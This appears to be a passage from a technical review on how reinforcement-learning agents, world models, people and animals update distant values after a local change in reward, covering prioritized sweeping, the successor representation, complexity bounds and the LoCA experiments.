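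Updating $k = 2$ before $k = 1$ has changed does nothing, because the two values still agree. The ten states therefore have to be picked in order from the chest back to the key, though any number of other picks can come in between. Each pick has a one in ten chance of being the next state in that order, so the whole correction takes 100 simulated updates on average. An agent that makes ten simulated updates per real step makes 100 in a single walk, whereas one-step learning needed 97 walks for half the correction.

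About 90 of those 100 updates change nothing, and the number of wasted updates grows with the number of states. If the corridor is part of a world with 1,000 states, the right state is picked about once every 1,000 updates, so the correction takes 10,000 updates on average.

### Prioritized sweeping

Moore and Atkeson's prioritized sweeping removes most of this waste by choosing which state to update next. Its model also lists each state's predecessors, the states from which the agent has reached it. The agent keeps a queue of states whose stored values disagree with the model, ordered by the size of the disagreement,

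$$\left|\,\hat r(s) + \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)\,\right|,$$

where $\hat r(s)$ is the reward in the model and $s'$ the recorded next state. It updates the state at the front of the queue, checks that state's predecessors, and adds any whose disagreement exceeds a small threshold.

On the first empty day, the model gives 0 for opening the chest, but the stored value is 1. They differ by 1, so the state at $k = 1$ enters the queue. The agent sets its value to 0 and looks up its only predecessor, $k = 2$. The stored value there is 1, but the reward plus the next value is now $0 + 0$, so $k = 2$ also enters the queue with a difference of 1. Updating it adds $k = 3$ to the queue, and so on. After ten updates, the key's value is 0 even though the agent hasn't left the chest, and the next morning it takes the coin.

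In the world with 1,000 states, the number is still ten, because the other 990 states never enter the queue. The list of predecessors also solves the problem of the two corridors, where a stored 1 didn't show whether it came from the chest or the coins. A sweep that starts at the chest reaches only the states that lead to it.

The threshold reduces computation when a change shrinks as it spreads back from the chest. Suppose each step leads towards the chest only half the time, so the change halves at every step. With a threshold of 0.01, the sweep stops after seven states, since $0.5^7 \approx 0.008$. The small disagreements this leaves can add up. If each state can have a disagreement of up to 0.01, the error at distance $k$ can reach $0.01k$, which is 0.1 at the key.

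### The delay that remains

Updating distant values quickly also spreads errors to them quickly. If the chest gives 1 on 80% of days and the model stores only the last reward, one day without a reward lowers the key's value to 0. The agent then switches to the coin worth 0.5 and never opens the chest again, so it earns an average of 0.3 less per day from then on.

The model has to average the chest's rewards, so its entry for the chest behaves like the estimated value of a bandit arm. With a step size of 0.1, the entry gets halfway to a new average in 7 walks, and so does the key's value, which the agent recomputes each day. A change detector works here too. In the bandit example, the GLR test needed 43 rewards to raise an alarm. After the alarm, the average of the rewards since the estimated change becomes the new entry, and ten updates carry it back to the key. For a key 100 steps away,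 the agent would still need 43 walks, followed by 100 updates.

Recomputing values from a model of the task is the clearest case in which detecting a change in reward corrects a distant value. It works only if the agent has a correct record of what leads to what and still visits the place where the reward changed.

### The successor representation

Dayan's successor representation splits each value into two parts that the agent learns separately. One part is the expected number of future visits to every state, with later visits discounted:

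$$M^{\pi}(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{H} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \mathbf{1}\{s_i = s'\} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s'\}$ is 1 if the agent is in state $s'$ at step $i$ and 0 otherwise. The other part is a reward weight $w(s')$ for each state, the average reward received there. A value is visits times weights, added up over all states:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s, s')\, w(s').$$

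In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent reaches the chest nine steps after the key, so the expected discounted visits from the key to the state in front of the chest are $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. That state has a weight of 1 and every other state has a weight of 0, so the key's value is also 0.39. When the chest becomes empty and the agent corrects the weight to 0, the same sum gives 0 for the key and the other nine states. If the agent instead moves the weight by a tenth per walk, the first empty chest lowers the weight to 0.9 and the key's value proportionally, to 0.35.

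The agent needs no sweep because it has already done the work. It learns the visits with a prediction error of their own,

$$M(s, \cdot) \leftarrow M(s, \cdot) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_s + \gamma M(s', \cdot) - M(s, \cdot)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_s$ is a list with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere, and $s'$ is the next state. This is one-step learning again. Starting from zeros with $\alpha = 0.1$, the entry that links the key to the chest takes 97 walks to reach half its final size. The agent waits once, when it learns the route, and every later change in reward on that route reaches the key at once.

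For a task with 1,000 states and ten actions, the table of visits has a million entries, a table of action values has 10,000, and a full table of transition probabilities has ten million.

The visits are also stored estimates, so they can become outdated. Suppose the chest stays full but a wall now blocks the corridor at $k = 5$, so the walk ends there. No reward weight has changed, and the key keeps its value of 0.39 although it no longer leads to the chest. The agent has to relearn the visits, starting at the wall and moving back one state at a time. With daily walks and $\alpha = 0.1$, half of that correction reaches the key after 57 walks. Psychologists use this difference between changes in reward and changes in route to test how people store values.

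Another limit is that the table records where the agent goes under its current policy $\pi$. Suppose the key also opens a cupboard beside the chest, which holds a reward of 0.6. The agent has seen this reward but always goes to the chest instead. If the chest goes empty, the best plan is to carry the key to the cupboard, which makes the key worth $0.6 \times 0.39 \approx 0.23$. But the table contains no visits to the cupboard, so the value it gives for the key is 0.

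| Change | Correct value of the key | Value from the successor representation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| The chest goes empty | 0 | 0 |
| A wall blocks the corridor | 0 | 0.39 |
| The chest goes empty, but the cupboard still pays 0.6 | 0.23 | 0 |

In the last case, an agent offered a coin worth 0.2 would take it and so stop making the walks that could update its table. Prioritized sweeping gets this case right if the model includes the cupboard and each update uses the best available action.

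### How much computation an update can need

Prioritized sweeping needed only ten updates because only ten states led to the chest. In a large task, nearly every state may lead to the place where the reward changed. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) asked how much computation the smallest possible change can require in the worst case.

The setup starts with a solved task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. An opponent then makes a long series of changes. Each one affects a single action in a single state, and may alter its reward or shift some probability from one next state to another. The agent learns of each change immediately, so it doesn't have to detect any. After each change, it only has to know the optimal value of the starting state, to within a set error. It doesn't have to keep a full table up to date,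 which would be impractical because one change can alter the best action in almost every state.

They proved that, if a certain hypothesis about logic problems holds, no algorithm can do this in much less than $SAH$ time per change, averaged over the series. With so little time, the agent couldn't even tell whether the optimal value reaches $H/4$ at some point in the series or never exceeds $H/100$. Recomputing everything from the last step to the first takes about $SAH$ time when each action has only a few possible outcomes. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, $SAH$ is 100,000.

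#### The reduction

The proof turns a problem about overlapping sets into a series of changes. Given $n$ sets $B_1, \dots, B_n$ and $n$ sets $C_1, \dots, C_n$, all drawn from a small pool of elements, the problem is to tell whether some $C$ lies inside some $B$ or every pair overlaps only slightly. Comparing all pairs takes about $n^2$ steps.

In the constructed task, the agent chooses one of the sets $B$ and then lands on a random element of it. The agent receives a reward if that element is in the current set $C$. The value of the starting state is therefore the largest fraction of any $B$ that lies in $C$.

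For example, let $B_1 = \{1,2,3,4\}$, $B_2 = \{3,4,5,6\}$ and $C = \{1,2\}$. Choosing $B_1$ earns a reward half the time and choosing $B_2$ never does, so the value is ½. The opponent then replaces $C$ with $\{1,5\}$ by removing the reward from element 2 and adding one to element 5, both at the far end of the task. Each choice now earns a reward a quarter of the time, so the value is ¼. The single value at the start thus summarizes a comparison of $C$ with every $B$.

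When the sets $B$ are much larger than the sets $C$, even full containment gives a small share. Papadimitriou and Peng therefore give the agent further attempts if it lands on a wrong element. If each $B$ has $L$ times as many elements as each $C$, the agent gets $L$ attempts, and full containment leads to success with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{L}\right)^{L} > 0.63.$$

When the overlaps are tiny, the probability stays below 2%. Success earns a reward of 1 per step for the second half of the episode, which produces the gap between $H/4$ and $H/100$.

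About $SAH$ of the sets $B$ fit into the task at once. The opponent loads them in batches and runs through all $n$ sets $C$ for each batch, with a few changes per set. Leaving out small factors, that makes

$$\frac{n}{SAH} \times n = \frac{n^2}{SAH}$$

changes. If the set problem really needs about $n^2$ time, each change must cost about $SAH$ on average.

The difficulty comes from choosing the best action. Under a fixed policy, an agent with a successor representation could account for a change in one reward just by multiplying the change in weight by the expected visits. In the constructed task, each new $C$ can make a different $B$ the best choice, and the agent can't tell which from the expected visits it learned under the old choice.

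#### Adding an action

Papadimitriou and Peng also prove that changes are much cheaper to handle if they only add new actions. Their algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^5}{\varepsilon^3}$$

time per added action, leaving out logarithms, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. The number of states doesn't appear. With $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the expression comes to 100,000, about the same as $SAH$ in the task with 1,000 states. With a million states, $SAH$ would be 100 million and the cost of adding an action would stay the same.

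A new action never lowers optimal values, since the agent can ignore it. The algorithm passes an increase back to earlier states only when it exceeds $\varepsilon/4H$. No value can exceed $H$, so each state passes back at most $4H^2/\varepsilon$ increases, no matter how many actions are added.

A rise in an existing reward fits this case too, because the agent can treat it as a new action that leads to the same places and gives more reward. Handling chests that refill therefore takes little computation, as long as none go empty in between. The lower bound applies to series of changes in which some things get worse.

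### After the refutation of SETH

The theorem assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns a logic problem called $k$-SAT. A $k$-SAT formula has $n$ yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving at most $k$ of the variables. The problem is to decide whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. According to SETH, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps.

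SETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found algorithms that are faster than it allows. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the plain exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$. SETH implies that hypothesis, so it is also false, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm solves $k$-SAT for every fixed $k$ in about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ time.

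The bound of nearly $SAH$ per change has therefore lost its support, but it hasn't been shown to be false, and nobody has turned the new algorithms into a fast way to update values. Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams (2017), in *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P*, showed that a fast algorithm for the set problem would give a fast one for $k$-SAT, and Papadimitriou and Peng showed that fast updates would give a fast algorithm for the set problem. But a fast algorithm for $k$-SAT doesn't give a fast algorithm for the set problem or fast updates. Fortnow points out that, in general, the failure of these hypotheses doesn't make their consequences false.

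*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another hypothesis of this kind. Some problems connected to it had known reductions in the useful direction, so the refutation immediately gave faster algorithms for them. Many others only lost their lower bounds, so faster algorithms for them may exist but have yet to be found. Updating values belongs to the second group.

The orthogonal vectors conjecture may provide a new foundation for the bound. The problem is to decide whether any two of $n$ lists of zeros and ones have no 1 in the same position, and researchers conjecture that this takes about $n^2$ time. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the conjecture is still open after the refutation and proves a version of it for a restricted kind of circuit. Chen and Williams (2018), in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors*,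 showed that for short lists, either this problem and finding the largest overlap to within a factor of 100 both have algorithms substantially faster than $n^2$, or neither does.

A factor of 50 is a large enough gap for Papadimitriou and Peng's proof, so their theorem could plausibly be restated with the new conjecture in place of SETH. Someone would still have to check the details, because their version of the set problem uses sets of equal size and asks about full containment, which Chen and Williams don't require.

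An older and weaker hypothesis about logic problems, which rules out algorithms that take $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, is less useful here. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that it preserves many exponential lower bounds with a slightly smaller exponent. But the reduction to the set problem splits the $n$ variables into two halves and builds a set for each of the roughly $2^{n/2}$ assignments to a half. Writing these sets down takes longer than $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps when $n$ is large, so the hypothesis doesn't limit how quickly an algorithm can compare them.

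The refutation has no practical effect on planning either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can hold.

### Restarting or updating

Papadimitriou and Peng concluded that restarting may be preferable to updating, and suggested that agents explore after each change and restart once further exploration brings little benefit. That advice relied on the bound, because an agent loses little by recomputing if an update always takes nearly as much computation as a full recomputation. Without the bound, a much faster update may exist even in the worst case. The advice could still be right, but the theorem no longer supports it.

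The advice also went further than the theorem, even when SETH still seemed safe. The theorem concerns computing time for an agent that already knows the new rewards and transitions. Restart methods such as RestartQ-UCB, which Papadimitriou and Peng cite as an example, also make the agent collect new data. Collecting that data took 145 walks in the corridor, while recomputing the values from a correct model takes none.

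## Experiments where the agent sees only the area around the reward change

In the corridor, a model-based agent can correct the key's value without walking through it again if its record of the corridor is right. That record is a table, so changing the entry for the chest doesn't change the others. Agents that learn from images keep their model in a neural network, and training the network on one part of a task can change its predictions for the rest. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced an experiment called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) to test whether such agents can still update the values of distant states when a reward changes. The experiment is modelled on tests that neuroscientists use with people and rodents.

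### Two end states and a one-way zone

A LoCA task has two end states, T1 and T2, that are far apart. At first, reaching T1 gives a reward of 4, reaching T2 gives 2, and every other step gives 0. The agent can enter a small zone around T1 but cannot leave it.

In the first phase, the agent starts episodes from points all over the task and trains until it has learned to go to T1. The experimenters then lower the reward at T1 to 1 without telling the agent, and start every training episode inside the zone. During training, the agent repeatedly receives the new reward but never sees anything outside the zone. From time to time, the experimenters freeze its learning and test it from starting points outside the zone. In the corridor, this would be like putting the agent in front of the empty chest every day and then checking whether it still picks up the key.

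Noticing the change is therefore as easy as it can be, and a failure in the test points to carrying or acting.

In one test task, a grid of 25 by 4 cells, the local change in reward reverses the direction the agent should take from nearly every cell outside the zone. The discount factor is 0.97, so a delay of 23 steps roughly halves a reward ($0.97^{23} \approx 0.496$). Before the change, T1 is the better goal unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2. Afterwards, T2 is better unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T1.

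To score an agent, van Seijen and colleagues added a third phase, in which it trains on the changed task from everywhere. If $f_i$ is the fraction of episodes in the $i$-th test that reach T2 in time, and $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training steps between tests, then

$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta_{\text{train}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the agent went to T2 from the very first test. These are their results on the grid, in thousands of training steps, next to the regret of the same methods when they learned the changed task from scratch:

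| Method | From scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, full replanning | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| The same, learning its model with a tenth of the step size | 78.79 | 0.00 |
| Learned model, updating only the current state's value | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| SARSA with eligibility traces | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |

The slow model learner did worse than Q-learning when learning from scratch, but it adapted perfectly to the reward change. How fast an agent learns a task is therefore a poor guide to whether it can adapt to a later change.

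Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans by searching through a learned neural model and had the best results on Atari games at the time. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the hilltop, and T2 was standing almost still in the valley. Reaching either one took 80 to 120 steps. MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2.24, clearly better than SARSA's 7.30, but a perfect planner would have scored 0 on this simple task.

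### Three planners that differ in one detail

In the third phase, an agent can go everywhere again, so a low regret may just reflect fast relearning by ordinary means. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, therefore judged agents in the second phase, while they were still confined to the zone. They counted an agent as adaptive if its average return in the tests came close to the best possible. They did not judge agents that never learned the first task.

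They compared three planners on the grid, now with a 25% chance that a move goes in a random direction. Each planner learned a model and updated one stored value per step:

- The random-state planner predicted one step ahead and updated a state picked at random from the whole grid.
- The current-state planner used the same kind of model but updated only the state it was in.
- The two-step planner updated random states, but its model predicted where the agent would be two steps later.

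Over ten runs, all three learned the first task about equally well. After the change, only the random-state planner switched to T2.

The current-state planner had a correct model but never applied it outside the zone. Suppose the zone begins three steps from T1 and the agent makes no random moves. The stored value at distance 3 has fallen to $0.97^2 \approx 0.94$. The values at distances 4, 5 and 6, outside the zone, still reflect the old reward and are 3.65, 3.54 and 3.43. At distance 4, the value is 0.94 ahead and 3.54 behind, so the agent steps back. At distance 5, it is 3.65 ahead and 3.43 behind, so the agent steps forward. It moves between these two distances until the episode ends.

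Wan and colleagues saw this behaviour in both planners that failed. These planners corrected only some of their values and earned less reward than SARSA, which has no model and corrected none. SARSA had no chance to update its stored value for entering the zone, so it kept walking to T1 and collected the reward of 1.

The two-step planner failed because its model depended on the agent's old behaviour. The model predicts where an action leads after two steps, and during training the second step was usually towards T1. A step away from T1 was therefore usually followed by a step back, which left the agent where it started. As a result, the model contained almost no route to T2, however often the planner updated its values.

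Van Seijen and colleagues had already found that this problem gets worse when the model predicts further ahead. With models that looked one, two and five steps ahead, the regret when learning from scratch fell from 42.98 to 40.25 and then 34.51, while the LoCA regret rose from 1.68 to 24.87 and then 34.77. Longer returns sped up the correction in the corridor because the agent kept walking its whole length. In LoCA, the agent can't collect new long sequences outside the zone, so it only has those from its old policy.

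MuZero's problem resembles that of the current-state planner. MuZero stores its past steps in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. With each step it saves a value target, computed when the step took place. While the agent is confined to the zone, it computes no new targets for places outside, so replaying the old steps trains the network on the old values again.

### World models that learn from images

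Wan and colleagues next tested two agents that learn a world model, a neural network that predicts future observations and rewards. PlaNet uses its world model to search for a good sequence of actions before each move. DreamerV2 uses its world model to generate imagined episodes and trains a separate network, the actor, to choose actions in them. The agents controlled a two-jointed arm from 64-by-64-pixel images. One target served as T1 and another as T2.

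Neither agent adapted. The replay buffer held all past experience, so the world model kept training on old rewards of 4 as well as new rewards of 1, and its prediction for T1 stayed too high. DreamerV2 kept going to the worse target even after a much longer third phase in which the arm could move anywhere.

In a second version of the experiment, the experimenters emptied the buffer at the moment of the change and refilled it with 50 random episodes. This had the same effect as a perfect change detector with a global restart. The prediction for T1 became correct, but the predictions for the rest of the task became completely wrong. The buffer now held only data from the zone, so as the network trained on them, it lost what it had learned about T2, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

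An agent confined to the zone can't return to T2 to replace the data a global restart removed, whereas a bandit agent soon relearns what it lost. Any agent would have the same problem with a place while it stays away from it.

One method with approximate values did adapt. Wan and colleagues changed a linear version of Dyna to plan from a buffer of states the agent had visited. It came close to the best possible return on Mountain Car, even when half of the actions were random. Each state activates only a few of many features, so an update at T1 barely affects the prediction at T2. The buffer had to be large, because data from the zone soon filled a small one, and the agent then planned only from states inside the zone. When Wan and colleagues replaced the linear model with a neural network, the method failed at every buffer size they tried.

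### Deleting old data only near new data

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, solved this problem by changing which samples the buffer deletes. When an ordinary buffer is full, it deletes its oldest sample, wherever the agent collected it. Their buffer, LoFo, deletes the oldest sample from the neighbourhood of the new one. New samples from T1 therefore replace old samples from T1, and the samples from T2 stay until the agent goes there again.

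The agent has to know which states are neighbours, and two images can look alike although the places are far apart. It therefore explores at random at the start of training and learns a function $f$ that turns each state into a list of numbers. Training minimizes

$$\sum \left[\, \lVert f(s) - f(s') \rVert^2 + \Big(\beta - \sum_{\bar s} \lVert f(s) - f(\bar s) \rVert^2\Big)^2 \,\right],$$

where $s'$ is one action away from $s$, and the states $\bar s$ are other states picked at random. The first term pulls $s$ and $s'$ together. The second pushes the other states away until their squared distances add up to about $\beta$. Two states then count as neighbours if the distance between their lists is below a threshold. When a new sample arrives and its neighbourhood already holds $N$ samples, LoFo deletes the oldest of them.

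PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, so deleting single steps would leave gaps. For these agents, LoFo keeps the sequence and blanks out the old reward. The network can still use old steps to learn how the arm moves, which hasn't changed, but it no longer learns the old reward from them.

These are DreamerV2's reward predictions at the end of the second phase:

| Replay buffer | Predicted reward at T1 (correct: 1) | Prediction at T2 |
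|---|---|---|
| Large, deletes the oldest first | about 2.5 | kept |
| Small, deletes the oldest first | about 1 | forgotten |
| LoFo | about 1 | kept |

A model that averaged its samples would predict a reward of 2.5 at T1 if half of its T1 samples were old. Its prediction would fall below 2, the reward at T2, only when it had more than two new T1 samples for every old one.

With LoFo, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 came close to the best possible return. A neural version of Dyna also did so on Mountain Car, where LoFo held about 30,000 samples and the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million. On a small grid seen as an image, the two largest ordinary buffers worked for a while, because the new samples from T1 already outnumbered the old ones and plenty of data from elsewhere remained, but their performance then declined. The largest buffer never deleted anything, but by the end only a sixth of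 its samples came from the first phase. On Mountain Car, a buffer that keeps a uniform random sample of all past experience also failed.

LoFo is a forgetting rule that doesn't need to detect a change. In effect, it keeps a separate sliding window of data for each neighbourhood, which moves only when the agent visits. Forgetting should therefore act on the reward records at the place where the reward changed. The agent must also replace the old values of distant states, but it can recompute them from a model that is otherwise intact. Deleting the data about those states would remove information the agent needs to recompute their values.

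The method has limits. The arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, and longer routes would be harder to plan. Only the rewards changed, and random exploration was enough to learn which states are neighbours. LoFo also can't correct the stored reward for a place the agent no longer visits. If the reward at T2 had changed during the second phase, the buffer would have kept supplying the old one.

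### Noisy rewards and a slippery zone

In the original test, a single reward of 1 at T1 proves that the reward has changed. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) describes two harder versions. LoCA1 adds random noise to every reward. LoCA2 also gives the agent a 20% chance of slipping in the zone after the change, so its model of movement becomes outdated as well. The change is still fairly easy to detect, because the drop from 4 to 1 is more than four times the standard deviation of the noise.

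Their agent divides the task into regions by reward and gives each region its own list of samples and its own part of the network for predicting rewards. In the experiments it always found three regions: T1, T2 and everything else. A classifier compares each new reward with earlier ones. When it flags a reward as abnormal, the agent clears that region's samples and retrains only that region's reward predictor. Meanwhile, it keeps updating its values by planning with the predictions from all three regions.

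The agent adapted faster than LoFo on the original test and on both harder versions, while ordinary neural Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer failed. The efficient version of the method took about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent.

Grouping states by reward suits a task with two different rewards. But if several chests held equal rewards, the agent might put them all in one region, and emptying one would then make it discard good data about the others.

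### What newer world models have and haven't shown

Nobody appears to have published a LoCA test of a newer world model. The review *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, October 2026) still relies on the 2022 results for PlaNet and DreamerV2 when it discusses LoCA. It is therefore unknown whether DreamerV3, released in 2023, would pass. The review does cite evidence that DreamerV3 substantially forgets earlier Atari games when its replay memory is limited.

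Recent experiments with DreamerV3 mostly change how the agent's body or surroundings work. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) let robots start retraining when errors in predicted rewards or observations rise more than three standard deviations above normal. A simulated walker with a damaged joint largely recovered within 10,000 steps. The retraining uses no data from before the change. Discarding old data by emptying the buffer made DreamerV2 forget T2, but it does little harm here because the walker uses the damaged joint wherever it goes and so relearns everything it needs.

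Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, added a CUSUM test to DreamerV3 that monitors errors in its predictions of movement. After an alarm, the agent keeps its network but discards all except its newest 10,000 steps of experience. When Yang doubled gravity for a simulated walker, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later. When Yang instead triggered the response exactly at the change, the average return later settled at 459, compared with 256 for an agent that kept all its data. With gravity only 1.5 times as strong, the agent that kept all its data did better, with an average return of about 900 compared with 716. This detector might miss an emptied chest, since a change in reward alone doesn't affect movement.

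Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three kinds of buffer with DreamerV3. The figures are average returns over five runs:

| Change to the walker | All data | Newest 10,000 steps | Diverse mix of old and new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently weaker | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently broken | 232 | 404 | 418 |
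| Motors alternately weak and normal | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

They explain the trade-off with a simple estimate. Suppose an agent has $n_o$ old and $n_f$ fresh observations of some quantity, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the quantity has shifted by $M$ in between. The weight on the old data that gives the smallest expected squared error is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + n_f\left(\dfrac{1}{n_o} + \dfrac{M^2}{\sigma^2}\right)}.$$

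In LoCA, this formula weights old data very differently at the two end states. At T1, where the reward has shifted by 3, the old data should get a weight of 0.3%, given 100 old observations, 10 fresh ones and a noise standard deviation of 0.5. At T2 there are no fresh observations, so the old data should get all the weight. A rule based on age alone can't treat the old samples from T1 and T2 differently, because they are equally old.

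Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, tested DreamerV2, a model-based agent, in grid worlds where it could move freely. The agent adapted when a door began to need a different key and when harmless lava became harmful. But when harmful lava became safe and opened a shortcut, the agent never found it, just as Dyna-Q never found the shortcut in Sutton and Barto's maze.

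*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) reports that after DreamerV3-type agents learned several tasks in a row with all their experience saved, their world models still predicted the rewards and values of the old tasks almost perfectly, but their actors could no longer perform them. With the world model frozen, ordinary reinforcement learning on imagined episodes did not restore a lost skill in any of three runs. Training the actor to imitate its own imagined episodes, graded by the world model, restored it in all three. If this also happens after a change in reward, an agent could correctly predict that the chest is empty and still pick up the key.

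## Evidence from people and animals

People and animals can also learn that a reward has changed and keep making the choice that led to it. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) describes an early example. In 1982, Adams trained rats to press a lever for sucrose, then paired the sucrose with illness while the lever was absent. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it delivered nothing, so they could not learn from new rewards during the test. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but those with much longer training kept pressing.

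Psychologists call this kind of change in reward "devaluation". In their tests, as in LoCA, the subject experiences the change in one place and then makes a choice somewhere else. Adams's lever was only one step from the sucrose, so testing a more distant choice requires a task with at least two steps.

### Learning about a late reward

Gershman and colleagues ran a two-step task with students. The first choice was between two pictures, A and B. Picking A paid 2 cents and led to a green screen, and picking B paid 1 cent and led to a blue screen. Each screen offered a second choice. Over 20 choices without rewards, the students learned which screen each picture led to. They then learned the payments for A and B over 20 more choices. By then they picked A almost 90% of the time.

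Next, the students started directly on the green or the blue screen. The green screen paid 1 or 2 cents and the blue screen paid 10 or 25. A was therefore worth at most 4 cents over both steps, and B up to 26. Finally, the students chose between A and B ten more times without seeing any rewards.

Nobody in the experiment ever picked B and then received 25 cents. A one-step learner updates B only after choosing it, so it would have gone on preferring A. To raise the value of B, a student had to combine two separate memories, that B leads to the blue screen and that the blue screen pays well. (The late rewards didn't change in this experiment. The students only learned about them late, which creates the same problem.)

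Some students also had to count high-pitched tones during part of the experiment, which left them less capacity for anything else. These are the shares of choices that went to B before and after the students learned about the late rewards:

| Experiment | Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (119 students) | No tones | 12% | 56% |
| 1 | Tones while learning the late rewards | 11% | 41% |
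| 2 (172 students) | 30 late trials, no tones | 12% | 53% |
| 2 | 30 late trials, tones | 13% | 33% |
| 2 | 50 late trials, no tones | 11% | 45% |
| 2 | 50 late trials, tones | 10% | 54% |
| 3 (106 students) | Tones, then no rest | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | Tones, then three minutes of rest | 11% | 54% |
| 4B (92 students) | No tones in the final test | 10% | 46% |
| 4B | Tones in the final test | 8% | 48% |

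Even without tones, the students picked B only about half the time. The spread between students suggests that most either switched to B almost completely or hardly switched at all. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of their final share of B choices was about 0.4. It would have been about 0.16 if every student had picked B with a probability of 56% on each of ten choices.

#### Noticing without carrying

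Counting tones reduced the switch to B by about 0.37 standard deviations in the first experiment, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Distracted students may have switched less partly because they learned less about the late rewards. On the green and blue screens, they picked the better option 70% of the time, compared with 84% for the other students.

The second experiment makes this explanation less likely. With 50 late trials, distracted students still picked the better option on the later screens less often (84% against 91%), but they switched to B at least as often as the others. How well the students knew the late rewards therefore didn't determine how far they revised the first choice. In the first experiment, too, students who did better on the later screens were no more likely to switch.

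Among students who heard no tones, those with better working memory switched more, with a correlation of 0.33. Among those who counted tones, the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant.

#### Three minutes of music

In the third experiment, everyone counted tones while learning the late rewards. Half the students then took the final test immediately, while the other half first sat quietly for three minutes and listened to a piano piece by Prokofiev. The break gave them no new information about the task, but they picked B 54% of the time, compared with 40% for the students who had no break, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The reported test has 117 degrees of freedom, which implies 119 students, but the paper lists 106. The difference would be significant with either number.

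Dyna predicts this, because its simulated updates can continue during a rest. Gershman and colleagues simulated a Dyna agent that replayed two steps per trial, or one when distracted, and got a similar pattern.

Counting tones during the final test had no detectable effect in either of two experiments, with 40 and 92 students. It should have interfered if the students were instead working out the value of B during the test. In the first experiment, the data were about four times as likely if counting made no difference as if it did, and in the second, about five times.

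One complication is that B was the wrong answer in the final test, where the students earned only the immediate payment of 2 cents for A or 1 cent for B. Students in the larger of the two experiments were told in the instructions that their earnings wouldn't depend on second choices, but they still picked B almost half the time. Gershman and colleagues take this as further evidence for stored values, because an agent planning one step ahead would have picked A. But they can't rule out that some students planned two steps ahead by mistake.

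### Brain activity during rest

*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Otto and colleagues, 2018) looked for the replay itself by scanning the brains of 24 people who played a thief searching buildings for money. In each of four games, the players first learned a two-step route to the most money, and then started only in the later rooms. In two of the games, the amounts in those rooms changed so that the other first choice became better. The players had three 30-second rests during this second phase, and afterwards made the first choice four times without feedback.

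The players switched in the games with changed amounts, by about one standard deviation on average, and did not switch in the other two.

To detect replay, Momennejad and colleagues relied on the different patterns of brain activity that faces and places produce. If the starting point was a picture of a face, the later rooms were pictures of scenes, and vice versa. A face pattern during a rest after a series of scenes suggested that the player was remembering the starting point. They excluded the first ten seconds of each rest to avoid picking up activity left over from the last pictures.

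In the games with changed amounts, people who showed more of this replay also switched more, with a correlation of 0.54. With only 24 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. In the unchanged games, the measured correlation was −0.13. Replay of the later rooms didn't significantly predict switching either, which counts against the idea that attentive players replayed more of everything and also did better.

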